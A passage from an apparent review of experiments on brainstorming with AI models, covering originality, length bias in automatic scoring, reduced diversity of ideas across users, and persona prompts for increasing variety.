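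Turn-taking also seems to have prevented the drop in people's own ideas that other experiments found, because people had to keep contributing for the session to continue. If partners contributed equally, a person wrote about six uses per object with GPT-4o and about five with a human partner.

Beaty suggests that people draw on their own peculiar experiences, while a model tends to give predictable answers. Lai thinks participants may also have been less engaged when they worked with AI. But knowing that a partner is a machine does not always make people less engaged. In *Electronic Brainstorming With a Chatbot Partner*, an experiment from before ChatGPT, 120 people brainstormed with the same automated script, which the researchers described to some as a chatbot and to others as a person. Those who believed they had a chatbot produced more ideas, and more varied ones. The script was much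 simpler than GPT-4o, though, and a partner that writes long, polished suggestions may be more discouraging.

### Another student, ChatGPT or Google

Min Tang and colleagues had published a similar comparison in 2025. They assigned 202 university students in Germany to work with another student, with Google, or with ChatGPT under one of two sets of instructions. The four tasks were to find unusual uses for pants, find unusual uses for a fork, imagine the consequences of a world without food, and propose a creative solution to the most serious of those consequences (Dolan, 2025, *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*).

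Trained human judges found the human pairs' ideas the most original and clever on the first three tasks, with the largest gap on the fork task. Students with ChatGPT did no better than students with Google. On the problem-solving task, the conditions did not differ significantly. A second student doubles the working time, which should produce a longer list but would not by itself make the average idea more original, so the human partner seems to have contributed more than extra time.

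An automatic scoring system reversed the judges' result, rating the ideas produced with ChatGPT above those of the human pairs. Tang and colleagues found that the system favored longer answers, which they called elaboration bias. Dolan reports that ChatGPT's advantage disappeared when Tang and colleagues took length into account, but Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, describe the advantage only as significantly reduced.

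Creative confidence increased only in the human pairs. Students in those pairs thought both partners had contributed equally. Students who used Google mainly credited themselves, while those who used ChatGPT mainly credited the model. Someone who believes the model did most of the work has little reason to feel more creative. Students also found ChatGPT more helpful than Google, although the judges saw no difference in the ideas.

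### A model limited to one sentence

Researchers can also prevent a difference in length. Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test*, told GPT-4 to give one idea per turn in a single sentence, without preamble. Their 62 students at the University of Illinois each did three four-minute sessions in random order: one with a human partner, one with GPT-4, and one in which they only read a list of 16 ideas. After each session, the students picked the best uses, and online raters scored these for originality from 1 to 5.

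Ideas from the sessions with GPT-4 scored 0.11 points lower than those from sessions with a human partner (95% interval −0.37 to 0.16). Hemmatian and colleagues call the two partners statistically equivalent, but the interval is too wide to support that. Their effect sizes imply that students' average scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points, so the interval runs from a human lead of about 0.7 standard deviations to a model lead of about 0.3. A Bayesian analysis in the same paper gives a narrower interval and puts GPT-4 slightly ahead (0.06 points, interval −0.06 to 0.20). The prior is too weak to explain the change of direction, so the result seems to depend on how the analysis treats the data.

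Like Lai and colleagues' experiment, this one found no clear difference in originality between human and model partners once the model's extra words were accounted for. It did not find the human lead that Tang and colleagues' judges saw, but the interval is wide enough to include one. The studies also scored different things. The Illinois students selected ideas before the raters saw them, so a good choice could make up for a weak session. The paper reports no comparison of variety, where human partners had their clearest advantage at Penn State.

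The reading session allows a rare comparison with having no partner. Students who scored low on a questionnaire about how hard they pursue their goals were 0.35 points less original with a human partner than when they only read a list. High scorers were 0.25 points more original with GPT-4 than with the list. Among 20 students, those who said they had left more of the thinking to their partner had less original ideas when that partner was human. Hemmatian and colleagues suggest that less motivated people let a human partner do the work. If so, students loafed with people and not with the model, the opposite of what Lai suspects. But these results are exploratory and come from small subgroups, and with so many possible comparisons, some would look significant by chance.

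Students who first read very creative human ideas did better in later sessions with either partner, but this result is even less certain. Only about a third of the 62 students would have started with a reading session, and they were split among three different lists, which leaves roughly seven students per list. The statistical test nevertheless treats nearly 2,000 observations as if they were independent.

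### How a length correction works

The simplest way to correct for response length is to adjust the scores statistically. Tang and colleagues did this for originality, using the number of characters in each response. For example, if each extra word added 0.05 points to an idea's score on average, a model whose ideas were ten words longer and scored 0.5 points higher would have no lead after the adjustment.

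This calculation assumes that the extra words themselves raised the score. If they instead describe what is unusual about the idea, the adjustment removes real originality. It also works best when both kinds of pair produce some short ideas and some long ones. At Penn State, people's ideas averaged three words and the model's averaged 13. If few human and model ideas were similar in length, the adjustment would depend on a guess about how original a 13-word human idea would be.

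A second method is to cut each response down to its core idea and score it again. Domanti and colleagues did this with 4,813 alternate uses for a shoe and a fork, which 81 Italian students and ChatGPT-4o had produced separately. The three automatic scorers were ChatGPT-4o itself and two tools, OCSAI and CLAUS, that other researchers had built by training language models on ideas rated by people.

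The researchers divided the students into a more creative and a less creative half. They report that all three scorers rated the more creative half above ChatGPT-4o on core ideas, although the difference was only marginally significant for OCSAI. This comparison overstates the reversal, because each scorer's own ratings determined which students were in the more creative half. The table instead compares ChatGPT-4o with the average of the two halves, on a scale from 1 to 5. These averages are approximate because they give both halves equal weight.

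| Scorer | Model's lead, full responses | Model's lead, core ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained people | −0.05 | Not scored |
| OCSAI | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| CLAUS | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.77 | −0.35 |

The correction removes a third of the model's lead with one scorer, removes all of it with another, and puts the students ahead with the third. ChatGPT-4o's scores gave its own full responses by far the largest lead, which is a good reason not to use a model as the only judge of its own ideas. The human judges' scores showed no lead even for the full responses, but almost every idea scored 2 or less, which left little room for a difference to show.

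Models also kept some advantage in other experiments. Domanti and colleagues cite work by Arora and colleagues (2025), in which OCSAI still scored the core ideas of three models higher than those of students. In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban (2025) made the responses of seven models less wordy while keeping the ideas. The models' typical lead over 30 people fell from 1.46 standard deviations to 0.80. Wording therefore accounted for just under half of the original lead, at least with automatic scoring.

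In the same study, people's ideas were more varied than the models' by 0.85 standard deviations before the rewording and by 0.57 after it. Some of the sameness in the joint lists at Penn State may therefore come from GPT-4o's writing style, but that would not explain why people's own ideas were less varied when they worked with it.

### When detail is part of the idea

Whether a length correction is fair depends on what the extra words contain. One model's response in Arora and colleagues' experiment was to turn a shoe into a portable Zen garden by filling it with fine sand and adding pebbles and a toothpick rake. The response also included a promise of instant relaxation for tired feet. The core idea is "portable Zen garden". The sand and rake show how someone could make it, so a person judging usefulness should see those details. The promise is advertising, and it would be reasonable to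 leave it out.

People could also have supplied such details if the task had encouraged them to. Someone with a few minutes to list as many uses as possible writes "plant pot" and moves on, so a short answer doesn't show that they couldn't have developed the idea. The model's uncorrected scores are therefore higher partly because the pressure to be brief doesn't shorten its answers. Correcting the scores removes this advantage, but also any credit for developing ideas.

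The comparison seems fairer when the people and the model have the same word limit. In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked both GPT-4 and 102 pairs of people for solutions of 50 to 100 words to three problems: how to improve the food in a staff cafeteria, how to deal with disruptive employee parties, and how society could save water. Trained judges rated GPT-4's solutions as more creative than the human pairs' on the first two problems and about equally creative on the third (p = 0.73), although GPT-4 worked alone and answered only once.

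That experiment replaced both people, so it does not show how a person would have done with GPT-4 as a partner. But it is hard to attribute the model's lead to length when everyone had the same target length. The choice of target may still matter, because writing 100 clear words takes people effort and takes a model almost none, whereas a limit of a few words suits people's habits. GPT-4 did well against human pairs when it had 100 words, but it was not detectably better than a human partner when it had one sentence. The two experiments differed in many other ways, but this pattern would be expected if the model is better at developing ideas than at having unusual ones.

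Some finished texts can be tested on the market, so researchers don't have to decide how much detail is fair. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared advertisements made by two people with those made by a person and an AI agent that used GPT-4o. An AI judge gave the text from the human-AI teams higher ratings and predicted that it would attract more clicks. The researchers then ran the ads on the social network X for 20 days, where they appeared about 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. They found no detectable difference in click rate between the two kinds of team. An advertisement involves more than an idea, but this result is another reason not to rely on AI judges.

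### Turn-taking and speed

Turn-taking removes most of a model's speed advantage. When students and ChatGPT-4o worked separately in Domanti and colleagues' experiment, the model produced an average of 43.8 ideas for the two objects, nearly three times the students' 15.6. In the Penn State experiment, GPT-4o had to wait for its partner, so its speed could save some waiting but couldn't let it fill the list alone. Pairs with the model produced only about 20% more ideas than human pairs.

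The Illinois experiment restricted the model further. GPT-4 could give only one idea per turn, and a filter rejected responses that repeated too much of an earlier message. People paired with GPT-4 had to take strict turns, while two people working together could type whenever they liked, as in ordinary electronic brainstorming. The limits on GPT-4 make the content of its ideas easier to compare with a person's, but they exclude its most obvious use, producing 20 suggestions at once for a person to choose from.

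A manager deciding whether one employee with a model can do the work of two should therefore give more weight to experiments that let people use the model freely. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a person with GPT-4 matched a pair without it, but the model could help with every part of a written proposal, so the result does not contradict the alternate uses experiments. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a 2026 review, notes that none of the studies it cites directly compared a model that supplies ideas for a person to judge with one that acts as an equal partner.

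Short sessions also favour a fast partner. Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025), in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, criticise an earlier comparison that gave people only 30 seconds per object, and cite a meta-analysis in which longer time limits significantly increased originality. Four minutes is more reasonable, but still much shorter than a normal meeting. At Penn State, the human pairs' lead in variety grew as they continued, so a longer session might favour them more. Practice alone may not help people working with a model catch up, since Cambridge Judge Business School's *How human-AI interaction becomes more creative* (2025) reports that repeated rounds improved joint creativity only when people had instructions on developing ideas together.

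## Experiments on variety across many people's ideas

At Penn State, pairs with GPT-4o produced ideas roughly as original as those of human pairs, but their pool of ideas was much less varied. A model can even improve each person's idea while narrowing the pool. Suppose ten people each need a present for a teenager. Without help, they think of ten different presents, most of them ordinary. If they all ask a model and it suggests the same clever present to each, everyone has a better idea, but the pool has shrunk from ten ideas to one. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* that much of the disagreement about AI and creativity comes from confusing the novelty of single ideas with the diversity of a whole set.

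### Better ideas that overlap

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity*, Lee and Chung (2024) ran five experiments with problems that included choosing a present for a teenager, making a toy and finding new uses for unwanted items. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to search the web, or to work without help. The judges, who included three people with at least five years' experience in business, product management and consulting, rated ChatGPT users' ideas as more creative. Scimex's *Struggling with a creative task?* adds that ChatGPT was good at incremental improvements but did not produce radically new ideas.

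Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran the analysis and got the same results, with gains of 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations. In one experiment, they found no link between how long ChatGPT users spent on their answers and how creative their ideas were (a correlation of −0.08). The p-value implies about 94 users, so the true correlation could be from about −0.28 to 0.13, which makes a large benefit from extra time unlikely. Time is a crude measure of effort, but Lee and Chung had also found that ChatGPT's ideas scored about the same whether or not people changed them. If many people hand in roughly what the model gives them, those who ask similar questions will probably hand in similar ideas.

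In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School reanalysed Lee and Chung's data to see whether this had happened. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, they used a Google tool to score how close the ideas were in meaning, much as cosine similarity does. ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons, and other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. Chance alone would produce about two significant differences in 45, but the comparisons are not independent because they reuse data from the same five experiments. One experiment showed no clear drop, perhaps because its task left little room for variety even without ChatGPT.

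The most striking overlap came when people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. The Mack Institute, the Wharton centre where Meincke and Terwiesch work, reports in *New in Nature* that 94% of ChatGPT users' ideas overlapped with others. Nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas of people who didn't use ChatGPT were all different. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that the most unique concepts came from people who combined their own ideas with web searches, so consulting a computer doesn't necessarily make people think alike. The researchers also used GPT-4, whose ideas were more diverse than GPT-3.5's but still far less diverse than people's.

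The 94% figure does not show how many different toys there were. If 50 people had used ChatGPT, about three would have had a toy that nobody else proposed, while the other 47 could have shared two concepts or twenty. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* illustrates a related problem in programming. The number of distinct ideas per task did not differ significantly with and without a model, but people's solutions to algorithmic problems were much more alike with a model, even among correct solutions. The paper explains that a count of strategies does not show how many people chose each one.

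Wharton's reanalysis is compatible with Lee and Chung's finding. Both results come from the same answers, so differences between participants or tasks cannot explain why one result is favorable and the other is not. Lee and Chung measured how good each idea was, while the reanalysis measured how much ideas varied across people, and someone who needs one good present is no worse off if strangers buy the same one.

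Some of the overlap also came from the users, who often typed similar requests. Meincke recommends using several models, but *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that models from different companies also produce similar ideas.

### Stories and metaphors

An early experiment on story writing also found better work and less variety. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some could request one story idea from GPT-4, some could request up to five, and the rest had no help. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered ideas.

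Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than unaided stories and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which meant suitability for the audience and for publication. People who had scored low on an earlier creativity test gained most, and the most creative writers gained little. The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others rose by 0.9 points when writers had access to one idea and by 0.7 points when they had access to five. Similarity scores for the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the increase is about a tenth of that range.

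The design made some overlap likely because writers could not phrase their own requests. Everyone with the same topic received answers to one fixed prompt, which asked for a three-sentence story summary. Writers might have received less standard suggestions if they had been able to include their own ideas for a character or a twist.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) tested whether the overlap depends on what the model contributes. In the experiment, 644 people wrote metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class, and briefly explained each one. One group saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing. Another group wrote their own metaphors and then saw five suggested explanations. About half the participants were native English speakers. The table shows the metaphors' average similarity to the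 centre of their pool, so a higher number means less variety.

| Writers | No model | Model suggests metaphors | Model suggests only explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

The pool of ideas became clearly less varied only when GPT-4o supplied the metaphors. Without GPT-4o, non-native speakers produced a more varied pool than native speakers. When both groups saw the model's metaphors, this difference was no longer detectable, although the change in the difference was not statistically significant.

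The results for wording were different. When Dong and Yakura measured the metaphors together with their explanations, the text from both groups that used a model was more alike than the text written without one. Shared wording may also explain some of the similarity between proposals written with the model at Procter & Gamble.

Blind raters scored native speakers' metaphors 4.8 points higher out of 100 for novelty and surprise when the speakers had seen the model's metaphors. Non-native speakers showed no clear gain on that score, though raters found both groups' metaphors more apt and better explained. Dong and Yakura conclude that the model improved the weakest metaphors in the pool but not the best. The non-native speakers' results fit this conclusion, since their novelty scores improved only among the weakest metaphors. The conclusion is too strong for the native speakers, whose scores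 rose by 7.5 points near the bottom of the range and 4.5 near the top.

### When people see one another's ideas

In all these experiments, people worked separately, and the researchers pooled their answers afterwards. Members of a team see each other's ideas, which can make their ideas less varied even when no one uses a model.

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) tested this with 844 volunteers, many of them readers of a newsletter for creative professionals. Each person looked at example ideas for using an object such as a tire, then added one of their own, which became an example for the next people. Each chain of ideas ended after 20 people. In some chains all the examples came from people, and in others some or many came from GPT-3.5. The researchers had instructed the model to match the usual length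 of people's answers, so that longer text would not reveal which ideas were the model's.

In the human-only chains, ideas became more alike as people saw what others had written. On a 100-point scale, the typical distance between ideas fell by about 0.39 points per step (95% interval 0.05 to 0.73), or roughly 7 points over a chain. When many examples came from the model, the change per step was more than half a point higher, so the trend was close to flat. The model's ideas seem mainly to have kept people's ideas from becoming more alike.

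Ashkinaze and colleagues found that, across all the chains, people's ideas were more varied if they had seen many examples from the model. Seeing a few examples made little difference. The ideas were no more original, according to an automatic scorer trained on human ratings.

Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, let people and GPT-4o rewrite each other's stories. Each network had 25 positions in a grid and ran for 25 rounds. In each round, the writer at each position chose a neighbour's story and added to it. Every network began with the same story about a man called John, who thinks he has lost his key while his cat is playing with it. The study included 879 people, who each contributed once.

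The mixed network became more varied over time and ended as the most varied of the three. Although the GPT-4o-only network gradually lost some of its initial variety, which was the highest of the three, it still had the highest average across all rounds (0.880, compared with 0.860 for the mixed network and 0.823 for people). People tended to keep John and his key. GPT-4o often dropped the original plot, but its stories drifted towards the same dreamlike and cosmic themes. Shiiku and colleagues suggest that the mixed network benefited from both tendencies.

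Although the mixed network's stories were more varied, raters gave them an average of 2.33 out of 5 for creativity, slightly below the 2.48 for people's stories and far below the 3.57 for GPT-4o's. Unlike the human-only network, the mixed network improved during the experiment.

This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Each network required 25 × 25 = 625 contributions, and the paper reports 625 people in the human-only condition and 625 calls to GPT-4o in the model-only condition, so each type of network seems to have run only once. Stories in a network descend from one another, so one strange early story could affect many later ones. Judging by the reported numbers, GPT-4o also wrote about 59% of the mixed network's stories, not the half that the paper describes. The researchers measured variety by comparing the words in the stories, so two versions of the same plot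 could count as different if they used different vocabulary.

In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) used a task with a right answer. Players tried to find a hidden word, such as "compass", and after each guess saw a score for how close their guess was in meaning to the hidden word. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. In linked games, each round had a new player, who saw the best guess from the previous round. The players in these games were all people, all copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, or a random mixture of the two. Other people played all ten rounds alone.

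In mixed games, the proportion of guesses that were different words was 0.58, compared with 0.37 in games with only Gemini and 0.86 for people playing alone. Guesses in mixed groups were also less varied than those in groups of linked people. But the 0.86 figure exaggerates how much more widely people searched, because someone who makes all 100 guesses can remember and avoid earlier ones, whereas a new player who sees only the best guess may repeat many of them.

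Less variety did not necessarily hurt in this game, since good guesses are all close to the answer. Mixed groups had the highest average score, 87.8, compared with 65.3 for Gemini alone. They did better than human groups mainly because they improved sooner, and the human groups caught up in the last two rounds. Gemini scored much higher in mixed games than on its own, while people did about as well in mixed groups as in human ones. Most of the benefit seems to have come from people giving Gemini better starting points.

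Pairing Gemini with GPT-5.1, a model from another company, was less effective. The average score rose to 72.8, still well below that of the mixed human groups, and variety stayed at 0.37.

### Why the designs disagree

A model's effect on the variety of a pool of ideas seems to depend on what people would otherwise have in common. People who work separately don't see one another's ideas, so a model they all consult gives them a common source. People in a chain already share the ideas passed down to them, and a model can add ideas from outside the chain.

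People also used the models differently. Lee and Chung's participants asked the model for an answer and could submit it, while Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants saw the model's ideas among other examples and had to add one of their own. Ideas converged in human-only chains, and so did stories in GPT-4o's own network, so adding rounds doesn't guarantee variety.

Youngblood and colleagues object that pooling the work of isolated people does not show how a population of connected people behaves. They argue that the outcome depends on the mix of people and models and on how they are connected, and that mixed groups can be both better and more diverse than groups of people or models alone. The objection is sound, but these experiments do not show mixed groups that are both better and more diverse. In the story experiment, the mixed network ended with the most variety, but its stories scored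 lowest on average. The mixed groups in the word game performed best but had less variety than groups of people. Nobody has yet compared isolated and connected users on the same task with the same model, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement.

An ordinary meeting resembles a chain, since members hear one another's ideas. A nominal group whose members each use a model resembles Lee and Chung's experiments. One of the main arguments for working separately is that four people produce four independent sets of ideas. Overlap weakens this argument, because the sets are not independent if all four people ask the same model the same question.

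### When a narrower pool does harm

A team that shares one conversation with a model can ask it for ideas that differ from those it has already suggested. Youngblood and colleagues cite a study by Anderson and colleagues in which each person's ideas were about as diverse with ChatGPT as with another tool, but different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. A team may therefore be satisfied with its varied list while the company receives much the same list from every other team.

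An invented example shows how the number of people changes the balance between variety and quality. Suppose each person has one idea. People without a model pick at random from 1,000 equally likely concepts, and people with a model pick from only 20. For *n* people choosing from *C* concepts, the expected number of different ideas is *C* × (1 − (1 − 1/*C*)ⁿ). Suppose also that concept quality follows a bell curve and that the model raises the quality of every idea by 0.37 standard deviations, the gain for individuals at Procter & Gamble.

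| People | Different ideas without the model | Best idea without the model | Different ideas with the model | Best idea with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.03 | 3.7 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 48.8 | 2.24 | 18.5 | 2.20 |
| 500 | 394 | 2.96 | 20.0 | 2.24 |

The team of four gains from the model because its members seldom pick the same concept. Fifty people do about as well with the model as without it. Five hundred people do much worse with it, since they keep proposing the same 20 concepts. The group size at which the model starts to hurt depends on the invented numbers, and it would be smaller if most people chose the same few concepts, as ChatGPT users did in the toy task.

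These figures assume that someone can recognise the best idea. If the company's judgements correlate with true quality at only 0.2, the idea it chooses from 500 people would have an average quality of 0.59 without the model and 0.74 with it, so the company would still do better with the model, despite the narrower pool of ideas.

In a market, the value of an idea also depends on who else has it. Nine companies that launched the same toy would share its buyers, so each would earn less than expected from blind ratings of its idea. This can hurt a team even if its own list of ideas was varied. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, because each writer has a reason to use the model but readers may end up with a narrower choice of stories.

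Readers could still benefit if a model increases the number of books enough, even if the typical book gets worse. Youngblood and colleagues cite an estimate by Reimers and Waldfogel that new book releases on Amazon roughly tripled as AI-assisted writing spread. Average quality fell, but the value readers got beyond what they paid rose by about 7% because there were more moderately good books. These estimates are only weak evidence about variety.

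Overlap matters less when the people using an idea do not compete. If nine hospitals independently adopt the same good way to shorten waiting times, the overlap harms their patients only if an approach that nobody considered would have worked better.

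## Ideas from models alone compared with ideas from people

If a team with a model does no better than the model alone, it is unclear what the team contributes. Most team experiments, including Huang and colleagues', have no model-only condition, so their results can't show whether this is the case.

The comparison also matters because of cost. Terwiesch and colleagues estimate that one idea usually costs a company tens to hundreds of dollars, including meeting time, travel and overheads. Each additional idea from a model costs almost nothing. If a model only did as well as people, a company would need some other reason to convene a team, such as the team's knowledge of customers.

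### Product ideas from students and from GPT-4

Terwiesch and colleagues compared GPT-4's ideas with MBA students' ideas for physical products that US college students might buy for less than $50. The MBA students had each worked on this brief alone in 2021. In May 2023, the researchers gave GPT-4 the same brief and collected 100 ideas, then collected another 100 after also showing it six well-received ideas from a different class. GPT-4 wrote ten ideas at a time, with access to its earlier ideas or summaries of them so that it could avoid repeats. Its ideas averaged about 70 words, compared with 63 for the students' ideas.

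| Source | Ideas | Purchase intent | Ideas in the top 40 | Novelty | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 200 | 40.4% | 5 | 40.6% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4, brief only | 100 | 46.4% | 15 | 36.7% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, brief and six examples | 100 | 49.3% | 20 | 36.1% | 0.43 |

The purchase intent figures are average scores, not shares of people who would buy, and even GPT-4's ideas averaged just below the midpoint of the scale. The fairest comparison uses the ideas GPT-4 wrote from the brief alone, which scored 5.9 points higher than the students' ideas after adjustment for differences between raters and ideas (95% interval 3.0 to 8.8). Giving GPT-4 the six examples as well added another 3 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

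GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas, and students produced the other five. As Girotra and colleagues argued, the top ideas matter more than the averages if a company will develop only its best one. Terwiesch and colleagues say GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely to reach the top 10%. Because so few student ideas did, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 17.

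In their supplementary analysis, GPT-4's ideas scored higher than people's by a roughly similar amount throughout: 10.6 points among the weakest ideas, 5.8 in the middle and 8.0 near the top. A moderate lead like this is enough to fill most of the top places, because few ideas from either source score that high. This probably explains GPT-4's share of the top ideas more simply than their claim that it was especially good at producing them.

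Raters found GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel than the students', by about 0.4 standard deviations. Of the 400 ideas, students and GPT-4 each had 48 that were above the median for both purchase intent and novelty. GPT-4 had more ideas that were above the median only for purchase intent (74, compared with 30), and students had more that were above it only for novelty (69, compared with 34). GPT-4's ideas covered a narrower range of products, but the student ideas least like them tended to have lower purchase intent.

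### Could better wording explain GPT-4's lead?

GPT-4's fluent writing is unlikely to be the main reason its product ideas were rated higher than the students'. To test this, Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite all 200 student ideas in its own style without adding details, and a new panel of 203 people rated both versions. The originals averaged 55.6%, and the rewritten versions scored 0.9 points higher (95% interval −0.5 to 2.3). Even a 2.3-point gain would be only about 40% of GPT-4's 5.9-point lead.

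The researchers acknowledge that their students had been selected partly for communication skills and trained in pitching. GPT-4 therefore had little to improve, and it might improve an engineer's hurried note much more.

Because the rewritten versions couldn't add details, the test separates style from content, but it can't show whether raters preferred GPT-4's central ideas or the features it added to them. For example, one of GPT-4's own ideas was a bedside table with a wireless charger, a USB hub, a slide-out cup holder and storage for glasses and earbuds. If a student had proposed just a compact bedside table, the rewritten version would have described it more attractively without adding any of these features.

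The second panel also rated the students' original ideas 15 points higher than the first panel had, although the text was the same. That difference is larger than GPT-4's lead. An absolute score such as 46% therefore means little, but the difference does not invalidate either comparison, because each panel rated both sides. The second panel may have been more generous, or student ideas may look worse when GPT-4's ideas appear beside them.

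### Making a model's ideas more varied

GPT-4's ideas were much more alike than the students'. Rewriting all 400 ideas in one style removed only 10% to 20% of the gap. Terwiesch and colleagues also found that models' ideas were more alike than people's in data from three earlier studies. The gap was small for GPT-3's unusual uses for objects (a similarity score of 0.19, compared with 0.17 for people) and larger for GPT-4's answers about the consequences of imaginary events (0.27, compared with 0.11 for people).

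They then tried several ways to increase variety on the student-product task. The table shows diversity (1 minus the average similarity) for samples of 100 ideas.

| Source of ideas | Diversity | Gap to students |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 | |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 | 0.010 |
| GPT-4o with varied personas | 0.757 | 0.016 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 | 0.017 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 or DeepSeek R1 | 0.752 | 0.021 |
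| GPT-4o, solving problems students had identified | 0.739 | 0.034 |
| GPT-4o with design constraints | 0.735 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o with a step-by-step prompt | 0.698 | 0.075 |
| GPT-4o with the ordinary prompt | 0.679 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4 from the main study, brief only | 0.585 | 0.188 |
| Ideas made "bolder" twice | 0.575 | 0.198 |
| o3-mini | 0.495 | 0.278 |
| GPT-4o, new conversation for each idea | 0.452 | 0.321 |

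The pool of ideas from four companies' models was the only source whose variety did not differ significantly from the students'. But it was barely more varied than GPT-4 Turbo's ideas alone, so the choice of model seems to have mattered more than combining models. Newer models often produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, but not always. For example, the reasoning model o3-mini, released in January 2025, repeatedly proposed desk organizers.

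A persona is an instruction to answer as a particular person, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. Varied personas closed about 83% of the gap between GPT-4o and the students. Stranger personas, such as a Mars colonist or a sentient cloud, worked less well than personas of ordinary students. But in one of the earlier datasets, on business ideas for reusing materials, GPT-4's ideas were more alike with random personas than without them.

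The step-by-step prompt had GPT-4o draft ten short ideas, revise them to be bolder and more different from each other, and then write them out. This prompt closed about 20% of the gap. Repeatedly telling the model to make each idea bolder, without comparing it with the others, had the opposite effect. Many of the resulting products had added scents.

GPT-4o got the lowest score in the table when it generated each idea in a new conversation. Without its earlier ideas in the conversation, it kept producing similar ones. This result is the most relevant to teams whose members each consult the same model privately. Such a team could reduce the overlap by including a different persona or customer problem in each member's request.

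A company can also ask a model for many more ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues measured how far each student idea was from the closest GPT-4o idea. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 GPT-4o ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, and was still falling. They describe this as approaching human-level coverage, but they do not compare it with how closely a second class's ideas would have matched the first's. The student idea that was hardest to match was still 0.711 from the closest GPT-4o idea.

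These tests measured only variety. They do not show whether the more varied ideas kept GPT-4's advantage in purchase intent.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, combined personas with a step-by-step prompt. They collected ten ideas for fitness products from each of 99 people and from each of 99 separate conversations with GPT-4o. They sorted the ideas by area of fitness, psychological need and type of product, and counted the different combinations. People covered 208 combinations, compared with 89 for GPT-4o. Personas picked at random from a public collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised GPT-4o's count to 208. Personas based on well-known fitness entrepreneurs raised it to only 164.

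GPT-4o covered 240 combinations when given both personas and steps, compared with 196 for an equal number of people (83). Deng and colleagues explain that personas start conversations in different places, while the steps keep the model from elaborating on its first idea. People's ideas did not become more varied when they followed similar steps. Personas and steps together still ranked first when GPT-4o wrote its ideas one at a time, but by a smaller margin.

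The choice of measure may partly explain why GPT-4o beat people here but not in Terwiesch and colleagues' tests. Deng and colleagues found that the standardised gap between people and GPT-4o was two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as with their categories. The embedding software gave a "smart" kettlebell and a "smart" jump rope a similarity of 0.71, for example, but gave two people's suggestions to eat more fruit only 0.37.

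Newer models may produce even less varied ideas than older ones. In ten separate conversations, the first ideas from gpt-5.6-sol covered an average of 4.2 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for ten people. Personas still helped the newer model. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) adds that the personas that best represent a population don't necessarily produce the widest range of ideas.

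### Teams of models against teams of people

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) compared 114 human teams with teams made up entirely of models. The study used six problems, including plastic waste, employees who quit, and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". Each model team had three or six agents, which are separate copies of a model that exchange messages. Most model teams used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or o3, and some mixed models from different companies. Five trained judges scored the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing their source. Hu and colleagues rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get a creativity score.

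| Source | Creativity | Novelty | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| All model teams | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 teams, no discussion | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 teams, open discussion | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 teams, repeated attempts to beat the best idea | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| o3 teams (high reasoning effort), open discussion | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

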